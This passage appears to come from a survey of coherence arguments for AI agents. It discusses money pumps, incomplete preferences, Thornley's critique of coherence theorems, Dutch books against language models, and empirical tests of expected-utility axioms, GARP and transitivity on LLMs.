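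*There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, gives a general proof that the policy never forces the agent to choose against a strict preference. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and that the agent knows the offers in advance and can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the policy forced the agent to take D at the end, although it preferred E. Then E must be worse than some option X that the agent turned down earlier. By transitivity, D is also worse than X, so the policy would forbid both. But an agent that plans ahead would not have continued to a point where every outcome was worse than something it had turned down. Because the proof relies on transitivity, it fails for a preference cycle. Sami Petersen developed a formal account of this kind of policy later in 2023.

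The policy needs an exception for new information. Suppose an agent turns down $50 for a gamble it prefers, and the gamble pays only $10. If somebody then offers it $49 for the $10, it should accept, even though it turned down $50 earlier. Thornley agreed to limit the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing relevant since the earlier choice.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had proposed that an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. This rule also stops the agent from trading A⁺ for B and then B for A. But if the agent starts with A and could trade it for B and then B for A⁺, it refuses the first trade and never gets A⁺, the better draft.

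### Thornley's critique and the replies

Thornley argues that none of the theorems people cite for premise 1 supports it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage theorems show that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, and neither theorem involves dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems involve sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, so an agent with coherent probabilities can still have cyclic preferences.

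The best candidate for a coherence theorem is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. It shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. However, the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences rather than deriving them. Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that his examples were intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, rather than theorems.

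Oliver Habryka objected in the comments on Thornley's post that the title was plainly wrong, since there are theorems about coherent agents. He also doubted that many people believed the strong conclusion. A powerful AI could violate the axioms in one trivial situation that never arises, and the practical argument would hardly change. Thornley answered that he was attacking a weaker claim, that every agent without an expected-utility representation would follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. The agent with the draft reports is a counterexample to that claim.

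Yudkowsky replied that he could complete the missing theorem. He would use the usual money pump against cyclic preferences, and wherever an agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a pump. He argued that the agent shouldn't object, since it had no preference between them. But lacking a preference doesn't commit an agent to accepting every swap, and Thornley's policy specifies which swaps to refuse.

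Yudkowsky also compared Thornley's example to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything, and pointed out that turning down free money is a dominated strategy too. The comparison seems unfair to an agent that can work hard to produce better drafts but doesn't rank some pairs of options. It might refuse to trade A for B plus $10, but that is a loss only if it prefers B plus $10 to A.

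The discussion made more progress on transitivity. Thornley had said that the usual money pump rules out only cycles of strict preference. A commenter then described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Starting with C, it pays $1 for B and $1 for A, then accepts $1 to go back to C, which leaves it with C and a dollar less. Thornley accepted this case, but not the version where the agent has a gap between A and C instead of indifference.

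In that case, the agent might pick C over A and then pay a cent to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. An agent that knows about these offers will take A at the start. It will even pay a cent for A at the start, because choosing C would lead it to pay two. Thornley found this behaviour odd but not dominated. He also said he had become less convinced that advanced AI agents would know their future offers. If they don't, we can learn more from money pumps about how such agents will behave. But even an agent with complete preferences can lose out when its offers surprise it. It might turn down A because it expects A⁺ next, and then find that only something worse than A is available.

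### Gustafsson's repair

Gustafsson tries to show that incomplete preferences are irrational even though the simple pump doesn't force the agent to lose. Thornley explains that Gustafsson assumes whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. After giving up A⁺ for B, the agent can reach only B and A. It doesn't prefer B to A, so taking A can't be irrational. But giving up A⁺ and ending with A is an irrational sequence, and Gustafsson holds that every irrational sequence contains an irrational choice, so the irrational choice must have been giving up A⁺.

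This gives a general rule that an agent should take A⁺ if the alternative is a later choice between A and B. Gustafsson uses the rule to build a pump that forces the agent into a loss at every step.

Predicting that AI agents will have complete preferences requires a different assumption, that their later choices won't in fact depend on options they can no longer reach. An agent that remembers what it turned down violates this assumption, and it has a good reason to remember. Another commenter on Thornley's post objected that Gustafsson's rule treats a gap in preferences as a tie. Suppose you can't compare apples and bananas, and you can either have a banana now or choose later between an apple and a slightly worse banana. A small risk that you will pick the worse banana would break a tie in favor of taking the banana now, but it doesn't show that the banana is better than the apple.

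According to Thornley, Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness. If the argument for completeness fails, an agent with incomplete preferences may avoid those pumps as well.

### Whether such agents come to look complete

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, pointed out that an agent that remembers its choices may look as if its preferences are complete. After giving up A⁺ for B, it must refuse A for the rest of the sequence. An observer sees it choose B over both A⁺ and A, which fits a utility function that ranks B highest. Lucius Bushnaq added that decision theory is only about behaviour, so an agent that behaves as though its preferences are complete does have complete preferences.

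Thornley accepts that after a wide enough variety of choices the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, but says this could take a very long time or never happen. Until then, the agent's past choices settle only some comparisons. It must refuse A, but if somebody offers A⁺ again, it can still accept or refuse.

Separate sequences of offers would be more informative. If the agent starts each one with no memory of the others, like a language model in a new conversation, it might show the pattern from the section on completeness, choosing B over A⁺ in one sequence and A over B in another, but never take A after turning down A⁺ in the same sequence. An agent that flipped a coin at every offer would probably take a loss early on, since its chance of getting through 20 separate pumps without one is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

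If the agent's memory persists, a tester could give several fresh copies the same offers in different orders. Copies with incomplete preferences may settle on different rankings depending on what they chose first, while copies with complete and stable preferences will agree on every strict preference.

### What a tester must establish before the trades

To show that an agent has lost something by going from A⁺ to B to A, a tester has to establish separately that it strictly prefers its starting position to its final one throughout the trades. The trades alone don't show this, because the agent might be indifferent between all three options or its tastes might have changed. In the cycle pump, the tester has to show that the agent prefers C with 10 units to C with 7.

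The tester also has to specify what counts as an outcome, because an agent that cares about the sequence of swaps, and not only about what it ends up with, may have paid for something it wanted.

A language model may also state a preference that doesn't motivate it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether offering models outcomes they had ranked highly would change the quality of their work. They conclude that coherent preferences in choice tests are not evidence that those preferences work as incentives elsewhere. A model that states cyclic preferences might therefore not pay for the trades in a money pump.

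Some measures of exploitability calculate a loss without any trades. Andrews discusses money-pump indices, which estimate how much an adversary could extract from inconsistent purchases. Suppose apples cost $2 and pears $1, and a model buys four apples and one pear. The prices then swap, and it buys one apple and four pears. It has spent $18 on five of each. A trader who bought the other bundle each time would get the same fruit for $12, so in principle the trader could extract $6. But nobody has shown that the model would accept the necessary trades.

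### Dutch books against language models

In 2025, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper studied exploitation of language models directly. According to Andrews, they observed that one can construct Dutch books from the models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their intransitive preferences.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give the most detailed figures in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges, using 100 combinations of stock and date. They asked each of the 14 questions in a separate session, then used the linear program from the previous section to find the largest profit a bettor could guarantee.

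In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a stock return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of the bet on each narrow range and sells a third of a unit of the bet on the wide range makes about 0.011, whatever the stock does.

The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding can't explain even the lowest figure, because the models answered to four decimal places. But a fee of 1% of the stakes would leave at most six of the 100 cases profitable against GPT-OSS-120B, so this model's incoherence might be hard to exploit in a real market.

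The profits also depended on the prompt, and irrelevant details in it could increase them tenfold. Telling GPT-OSS-120B how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, while adding a news headline or instructions for making the forecast made it less coherent.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests for another kind of incoherence by checking whether a model gives the same probability to two descriptions of the same event. If it gives 0.5 for one and 0.6 for the other, a bettor can buy a bet on the first description at 0.5, sell a bet on the second at 0.6, and keep 0.1 whether or not the event happens.

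*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers bets placed before and after a model receives new information. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance. It assigns equal probability to two possible weather reports, and its forecast would be 70% after one and 30% after the other. The average later forecast is 50%, so by the model's own probabilities its forecast will fall by 10 percentage points on average. If D is the largest difference between the current and average later probability of any event, a bettor can guarantee a profit of D/(1 + D) of the model's initial wealth. With D = 0.1, that is about 9%. The model could pass de Finetti's test both before and after the report and still be open to this guaranteed loss.

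All these figures rely on de Finetti's assumption that the model will take either side of a bet at its stated probability. Yudkowsky concedes that doing so would be a bad idea in real life, because a bettor who knows more than you can choose the side that suits them. A Dutch book is good evidence that a model's probabilities are incoherent, but it doesn't show that the model would accept the bets.

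### Whether exploitability falls with capability

Katja Grace argued in 2021 (see the section on outcomes) that incoherent agents lose things they want, which creates pressure towards coherence. The strength of this pressure depends on how often losing trades arise and how hard they are to avoid. Someone can profit from a cycle in an agent's preferences only if they discover it and can supply the goods. Buchanan and Foster point out that when a person delegates decisions to a language model, a counterparty who pumps the model takes the person's money. That gives customers a reason to demand more coherent models, at least if they notice the loss.

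Commenters on Thornley's post noted that finding consistent values for every option takes a lot of computation, so a capable agent might accept some inconsistency. Thornley also cites work by the philosopher Adam Bales for reasons to doubt that advanced agents will have even transitive preferences. Yudkowsky agrees that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but expects a powerful AI's remaining mistakes to be too subtle for humans to see. This weaker prediction is easier to test, because a money pump that people can design and that works reliably on the most capable models would count against it.

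The Dutch-book results give some support to the idea that better models are harder to exploit. Across the 15 models, Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between low guaranteed profits and accurate forecasts. However, the models' accuracy varied little, and forecasting stock returns is a narrow measure of capability. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training.

Evidence from training is closer to what the third claim requires. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning to forecast real outcomes, and that this reduced its arbitrage violations even though the training didn't target them. Incoherence makes forecasts less accurate, so training that rewards accuracy should tend to reduce incoherence. It isn't clear that the same would happen to preferences, which may have no correct answer to reward.

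Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Revealed Preferences* that, among 20 models, the more capable ones had stronger and more coherent preferences. Ge and colleagues suggest that training for mathematical reasoning is a key reason why reasoning models make more rational choices about risk than conversational ones. Both findings concern the coherence of choices and don't show whether more capable models refuse losing trades. A model could learn to refuse such trades without becoming coherent, as the draft-report agent illustrates.

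Some researchers also call a model incoherent when its errors vary a lot from one attempt to the next, but this is different from the incoherence that money pumps exploit. A model that always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A doesn't vary in this way, yet anyone who knows its preferences may be able to pump money from it. Conversely, a model that makes scattered mistakes on hard problems may have no stable cycle to exploit.

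A direct test would offer the same money pumps to successive generations of models, with each swap requiring something that the models demonstrably want to avoid. Wang and colleagues made models perform the tasks that the models chose, and found that they avoided tedious ones. A tester could therefore require extra alphabetising for each swap, after checking in separate choices that the model prefers to do less of it.

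## Tests of the axioms on language models

To run a money pump, a tester must first find preferences to exploit. For a language model, that usually means asking hundreds of short questions and counting how many answers conflict. The count depends heavily on how the tester asks, and a model can pass some tests without having stable preferences.

### Designing a test

Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI assistant has transitive preferences over seven tasks, such as summarising a report or checking a spreadsheet. The tester first has to decide what counts as the agent, because the same model may answer differently with a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), persona or sampling temperature, and a provider may update a model without changing its name. The tester should keep these settings and the model version fixed during the test, as well as whether the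 model can reason before it answers.

Seven tasks make 21 pairs. Asking about each pair in both orders, with three wordings and ten repetitions, takes 1,260 questions. Each question should start a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers may stay consistent with them. At a temperature of zero, repetitions add little, and most of the useful variation comes from order and wording. Andrews would count it as a violation if a model's answers conflict only because the tester reworded the problem.

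Repeating each question makes a coherent model less likely to fail by accident. Suppose a model has a firm ranking of the seven tasks but slips on one answer in ten. If the tester asks about each pair once, the model reproduces its whole ranking only 11% of the time (0.9²¹). If the tester asks about each pair 11 times and takes the majority answer, it does so 99.4% of the time, provided the slips are independent.

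### Random choices and simple rules

A test can also be too easy. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by simulating agents that choose at random and counting how many fail. With three options, two of the eight possible sets of pairwise choices are cycles, so a random agent passes a transitivity test 75% of the time. With seven options, only 5,040 of about 2.1 million possible sets are transitive, so a random agent passes 0.24% of the time.

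Random choice violates some axioms more often than others, which matters when comparing results across axioms. *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* tested four small open models on film recommendations. The models violated transitivity 5–13% of the time and Sen's α 37–65% of the time. Sen's α requires that an option chosen from a menu still be chosen when other options are removed. A random agent violates transitivity in 25% of trios, so the models did better than chance. But when one of the two unchosen films is removed from a menu of three, a random agent violates Sen's α half the time. By that standard, some of the models did no better than chance.

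A model can beat the random baseline by following a simple rule that doesn't reflect any preference between the tasks. A model that always picks the option with the longer description has perfectly transitive choices, and so does one that picks in alphabetical order. To expose such a rule, the tester has to rewrite the descriptions so that, for instance, the longer one now belongs to the other task, because asking more questions of the same kind won't reveal it.

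A model that always picks the first option can produce a perfectly consistent ranking. If the tester presents every pair in the order of a fixed list, so that task 3 always appears before task 5, the model ranks the tasks in that order. Reversing every pair reverses the ranking, so a tester needs to compare the rankings from the two orders as well as test each one for consistency.

### Budget choices

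A different kind of test asks the model to spend money on several goods, then changes the prices and asks again. Suppose it makes these purchases:

| Purchase | Price of apples | Price of pears | Apples bought | Pears bought | Amount spent | Cost of the other bundle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 | 2 | $10 | $8 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 | 4 | $10 | $8 |

Each time, the model could have bought the other bundle and had $2 left for more fruit. If it always prefers more fruit to less, it must strictly prefer each bundle to the other, which is impossible.

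The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to any number of purchases. A bundle x is revealed preferred to a bundle y if the agent bought x when y cost no more than x, or if a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y. GARP requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, x did not cost less than y when the agent bought y.

Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase optimal. To find such a function, we look for a number uₜ for each purchase t, and a positive number λₜ, such that for all purchases s and t,

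uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s at the prices in t − amount spent in t).

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought in purchase t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra dollar at that point. For the fruit, the conditions are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs must be positive.

If suitable numbers exist, we can give any bundle x the smallest of the values

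uₜ + λₜ × (cost of x at the prices in t − amount spent in t).

Anything the agent could have afforded in purchase t then has a utility of at most uₜ, so its purchase was optimal. The construction always produces a concave function. If the purchases fit any utility function for which every bundle has a better one close by, they also fit a concave one, so this test can't refute concavity. (In the Echenique-Saito test, by contrast, risk aversion does rule out some records.)

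The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how far a record is from satisfying GARP. A comparison between the chosen bundle and another counts only if the other cost at most a fraction e of the amount spent, and the index is the largest e at which GARP holds. Each bundle of fruit cost 80% of the amount spent on the other, so the index is 0.8.

An index of 1 doesn't guarantee that GARP holds. Suppose the second purchase had been three apples and four pears, for $11. At the first prices, this bundle would also have cost exactly $10, so the agent revealed that it liked the first bundle at least as much. But it then bought the second bundle when the first cost only $8, which violates GARP. At any e below 1, the $10 comparison no longer counts and the violation disappears, so the index is 1. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties with probability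 one, if the agent spends its whole budget and treats each purchase separately.

With only two budgets, the index is a very weak test. Suppose an agent with $10 picks a random point on each of the original two budget lines. It violates GARP only if it buys more than 3⅓ apples when apples are expensive and more than 3⅓ pears when pears are expensive. Each of these purchases has a probability of one third, so the agent passes eight times out of nine. Its average index is about 0.98. Adding budgets makes a random agent more likely to violate GARP, but an agent can still get an index of 1 on any set of budgets by following a simple rule, such as spending half its money on each good, everything on apples, or everything on whichever good is cheaper.

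In 2023, Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong gave GPT-3.5 budget tasks about risk, time, food and sharing money with others. Andrews reports that the average index was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than for people in comparable experiments. He considers the tests powerful enough for their purpose, but notes that the tasks used only two goods and relatively few budgets. A score this high fits stable preferences, but also fits a rule such as splitting the money equally. To distinguish the two, a tester could check whether the model buys different things when told to feed a child than when told to entertain guests.

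Later results were less favorable. According to Andrews, Wen (2025) found that personas such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Seror (2024) applied the same kind of test to moral preferences and found results that varied across models.

### The four axioms one at a time

Tak and colleagues tested all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms on open models from several families, including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

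| Axiom | Questions | Scored as a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | The same pair in both orders | Choosing differently in the two orders, or declining to compare |
| Transitivity | All three pairs from a trio | Inconsistent rankings, such as a cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a p% chance of $30 and otherwise $10, for p from 0 to 100 | Switching more than once as p rises |
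| Independence | Two lotteries, then each of them mixed with a third | A reversed preference |

The completeness score mostly measures how much the order of the options affects a model's choice. A model that always answers "A" gets 0%, and one that picks A or B at random gets about 50%, but neither result shows that the model can't compare the options. A model with a preferential gap can still score 100% by always resolving it the same way, such as by taking whichever payment comes sooner.

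Other studies use "completeness" to mean different things. Mazeika and colleagues use it to mean that a model answers decisively. Buchanan and Foster measure it as the probability that the model responds with one of the permitted labels, so a model that chose between those labels at random would get a perfect score.

The transitivity questions included moral choices, such as whether it is better to tell a lie that saves a life or to tell the truth and let someone die. Because "Indifferent" was also an option, a model that chose among the three answers at random would pass 48% of trios if the tester counted every inconsistency as a failure, but 93% if the tester counted only strict cycles.

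In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain. Tak and colleagues explain that they needed a known ranking of the outcomes to construct the mixtures. But this instruction gives the questions correct answers. In the continuity test, the gamble has an expected value of 10 + 0.2p dollars, so the model should take the $20 when p is below 50 and the gamble when p is above it. A failure shows that the model did the calculation wrong or didn't follow the instruction. It doesn't tell us whether the model's own preferences, if it has any, are continuous. (As the section on continuity explained, counting switches wouldn't test that axiom even without the instruction.)

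Their sample independence question is easier still. One lottery gives a 67% chance of $30 and otherwise $10, and the other gives a 67% chance of $20 and otherwise $10. The first pays at least as much whatever happens, so any agent that prefers more money to less should choose it, including rank-dependent agents that make Allais's choices. Questions like this can detect careless errors but not the best-known violations of independence, such as Allais's choices.

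Reasoning before answering consistently improved compliance. In a separate set of gambles without the instruction to maximise money, models that answered directly often barely responded to the difference in expected value between a gamble and a sure payment. When they reasoned first, they usually chose whichever was worth more on average. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar result from 2024, in which models chose almost completely rationally when they could write out their reasoning, but otherwise gave noisy answers and sometimes ignored the probabilities.

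*Levels of Analysis* relates this to a distinction in cognitive science between competence (an underlying ability) and performance (what someone does on a given occasion). A model that fails only when it has to answer at once may have the competence to choose consistently, but a product that answers at once won't benefit from it. Two of the four tests set the goal of maximising money, so the improvement on those two is evidence of greater competence at that goal, not of more coherent preferences.

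Tak and colleagues also found strong ambiguity aversion in most models. Each model could draw a ball from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls, or from one with 50 red and black balls in unknown proportion, and win $30 if the ball was red. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, much more often than people typically do. Olmo3-7B-Instruct mostly followed the order of the options, which made it look neutral.

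Choosing the known urn for a bet on red doesn't by itself violate expected utility, since a model might believe that the unknown urn contains fewer red balls, or be indifferent and pick the known urn out of habit. A stricter test would also offer the bet on black and add a cent to the unknown urn's prize. If the model still chose the known urn for both colours, it would have to give red and black each a probability below one half, which is impossible because one of them must be drawn.

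### Transitivity in moral choices

Researchers can test transitivity on almost any subject because the test doesn't require lotteries or budgets. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3. The models generally satisfied transitivity, and only versions trained to chat or follow instructions violated it.

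Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to five newer models in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, with worse results. They showed each model two short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven moral principles, such as physical care, fairness, loyalty or sanctity. They tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gives 12 choice sets per model and 60 in total.

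The models had to answer "1" or "2". Instead of sampling answers, Wasson and colleagues read off the probability that the model gave to each number as its first token (a word or piece of a word). They then compared each choice set with three standards:

- A single ranking: the more likely answers for all 21 pairs fit one ranking of the principles.
- A decisive ranking: one ranking fits, and the model follows it with a probability of at least 90% on every pair.
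- A mixture: the probabilities could come from an agent that draws a ranking at random each time it answers.

| Model | Choice sets | Single ranking | Decisive ranking | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 combined | 36 | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| All five models | 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets. Random answers would fit a single ranking about 0.24% of the time, so the choices have some structure. The failures are harder to interpret than the passes, because a set fails if just one of its 35 trios forms a cycle, even if the model was nearly undecided about one of the pairs.

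The order of the descriptions is a bigger problem. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad, and most of the other principles also moved to the opposite end of the ranking. We would expect this from a model that favours one position on the page, if the principles originally appeared in a fixed order. Some of the rankings that passed may therefore reflect the layout more than moral values. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but its results were the same in both orders for only three of the six severity levels.

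When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both the single-ranking and the mixture standards. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do. But none of these average rankings matched any of the individual sets, and Gemini passed the mixture test on the averages despite failing it in every set. A small example shows how this can happen:

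| Choice set | P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(A, C) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | B beats A, C beats B, A beats C |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | A beats B, B beats C, A beats C |

Wasson and colleagues call the average ranking an artefact. That seems right for averages across severity levels, because they combine answers to different questions. Averaging over the two orders of the options is easier to defend, because a bias towards one position can hide a real ranking, as explained in the section on choice frequencies. It would be useful to repeat the tests after averaging only over the two orders within each severity level.

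These results come from models that answered without reasoning, because the method needs the probabilities of an immediate answer. They don't cover Anthropic's Claude models, which don't provide those probabilities. The order in which a model ranks the principles is less certain than whether it ranks them at all, because human raters judged the examples of physical harm more severe than the examples of disloyalty at every level.

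### Dollar values and token probabilities

A ranking can be transitive even if the strengths of preference behind it are inconsistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such strengths, measured in dollars, were consistent. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. For some questions, they asked for the most the person would pay for one item. For others, they gave two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two.

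Suppose the model estimates that someone would pay up to $400 for flight A, which costs $300, and up to $500 for flight B, which costs $350. Flight A is worth $100 more than its price, and flight B $150 more. The model should therefore estimate that B could cost $50 more before the person became indifferent between the two flights. If its estimate is $10, no single set of dollar values fits its answers. Ford and colleagues also checked whether direct comparisons match chains of comparisons. If B could cost $50 more and still match A, and C could cost $30 more and still match B, then C should be able to cost $80 more and still match A.

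They asked each question repeatedly and looked for the dollar values that best fit the average answers. In all three domains they found large inconsistencies that more repetition would not remove, particularly between questions about one item and questions about two.

The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person however much they have already spent. This might be false for an expensive apartment, so the flight results are more convincing, because the sums are usually smaller. Ford and colleagues expect developers to use such judgments in shopping agents that act on a person's behalf, and inconsistent answers show that the model is unreliable for this purpose. They don't show that the model's own preferences are inconsistent, because the questions were about someone else's. Passing wouldn't prove much either, because a model could ignore the person's tastes and still pass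 by valuing every flight at $400 and answering every comparison with the difference in listed prices.

Tak and colleagues found a different inconsistency when they asked models for their own buying and selling prices for household items. Qwen3-4B gave an average buying price of $7.89 but an average selling price of only $5.17 for the same items, whereas people usually ask more to sell something than they would pay for it. A trader who sold the model an item and bought it back at those prices would make $2.72. In *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, the models' choices between gambles conflicted with the prices they set in 48.4% of cases at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest.

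Buchanan and Foster measure strength of preference inside the model. Before a language model picks a token, it gives each possible token i a score uᵢ, called a logit. The probability of picking i is then

e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(uⱼ/τ),

where τ is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. Buchanan and Foster show that this is exactly a random utility model in which the logits are the utilities and the temperature sets the amount of noise. For open models, an experimenter can read the logits directly instead of estimating them from repeated choices.

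The formula describes how a language model turns scores into probabilities for one prompt, and any scores would fit it, so it doesn't show that every language model has coherent preferences. Within one prompt, the scores always form a transitive ranking because they are numbers. We can test the theory by comparing prompts. If A has a 73% chance and B a 27% chance, the odds are 2.7 to 1, and under the theory, adding a third option shouldn't change them. If the probabilities become 60%, 35% and 5%, the model still ranks A above B, but the odds have fallen to 1.7 to 1.

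Buchanan and Foster's models could fail this kind of test when a clearly worse asset was added to the menu, as an earlier section described. But their rankings were close to perfectly transitive, and they avoided assets with lower returns and higher risk. These results may differ from those for the moral choices because each asset had only two numbers, and any fixed formula that combines them into one score produces a transitive ranking. There is no such obvious formula for moral descriptions.

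### Whether stated choices predict action

Nearly all of these questions were hypothetical, so the model did not receive the fruit, the flight or the money. Tak and colleagues print Qwen3-8B's reasoning about a choice between $20 and $30. The model wrote that it cannot receive money and that it would answer "Indifferent", but then it answered with the $30 option. It is unclear what preference, if any, this answer expresses.

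Self-descriptions are even weaker evidence. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which models' reported values did not predict their later judgments. Zhou and Ackerman's study of incentives suggested that even a consistent ranking may not motivate a model. Wang and colleagues found that models avoid tedious tasks when they have to do the task they choose. These two findings are compatible, because a model may choose the more pleasant of two tasks but not work harder on a third task to earn it.

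A direct comparison of hypothetical and real choices would offer a model the same two tasks in many conversations. In half of them the model would only say which task it would prefer, and in the other half it would have to do the task it picked. The tester would also need to know how often the model's answers vary within each condition. If the model makes its usual choice 90% of the time under either condition, two independent answers agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so 82% agreement between hypothetical and real choices would be no evidence of a gap between them.

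Tests with real consequences also assume that the model believes its choice will take effect, and that it chooses based on the consequence rather than on what the user seems to want. For most practical purposes, the tester can avoid the second assumption by testing the behaviour of interest directly. For example, a company that wants to know whether its agent will spend a customer's money consistently would do better to give it a budget and a shop than a questionnaire about fruit, which adds further assumptions.

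### One agent or several

Suppose a model buys the first bundle of fruit when told to act as an economist, and the second when told to act as a biotechnology expert. If we treat the model as one agent, its purchases violate GARP with an index of 0.8, but neither persona violates GARP on its own. Following Andrews's advice to fix a role for each batch of questions means treating each persona as an agent. Wen's result is then evidence against a persona's coherence only if the same persona made the conflicting purchases.

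Dividing the model into more and more agents would eventually make any theory of its preferences irrefutable. If every prompt creates a new agent, each agent makes only one choice, so no agent's choices can conflict. The tester therefore has to say beforehand which prompts belong to the same agent.

Whether a change of prompt creates a new agent depends on the question being tested. A developer who deploys an assistant with a fixed system prompt can treat the model and that prompt as one agent, and test it on the range of messages users will write. Changes of persona would then matter only if users can cause them. For a general claim such as "this model values physical care above loyalty", the ranking should also hold when the persona changes. In both cases, reversing the order of two descriptions shouldn't create a new agent, since nobody orders options to get different values.

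Emotional prompts are a harder case. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to act as a frightened person, it almost never gambled. A novelist might want that from a character, but if a stranger's message had the same effect on an investment assistant, its owner would reasonably call the assistant unstable. Training can change risk attitudes too. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. It is more natural to treat the retrained versions as different agents, because the change lasts across conversations.

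The claim that a model consists of several agents can be tested. If each agent has a transitive ranking and chance determines which one answers, regardless of the question, the model's choice probabilities must satisfy the mixture standard that Wasson and colleagues used. The probabilities failed that standard in 47 of the 60 choice sets.
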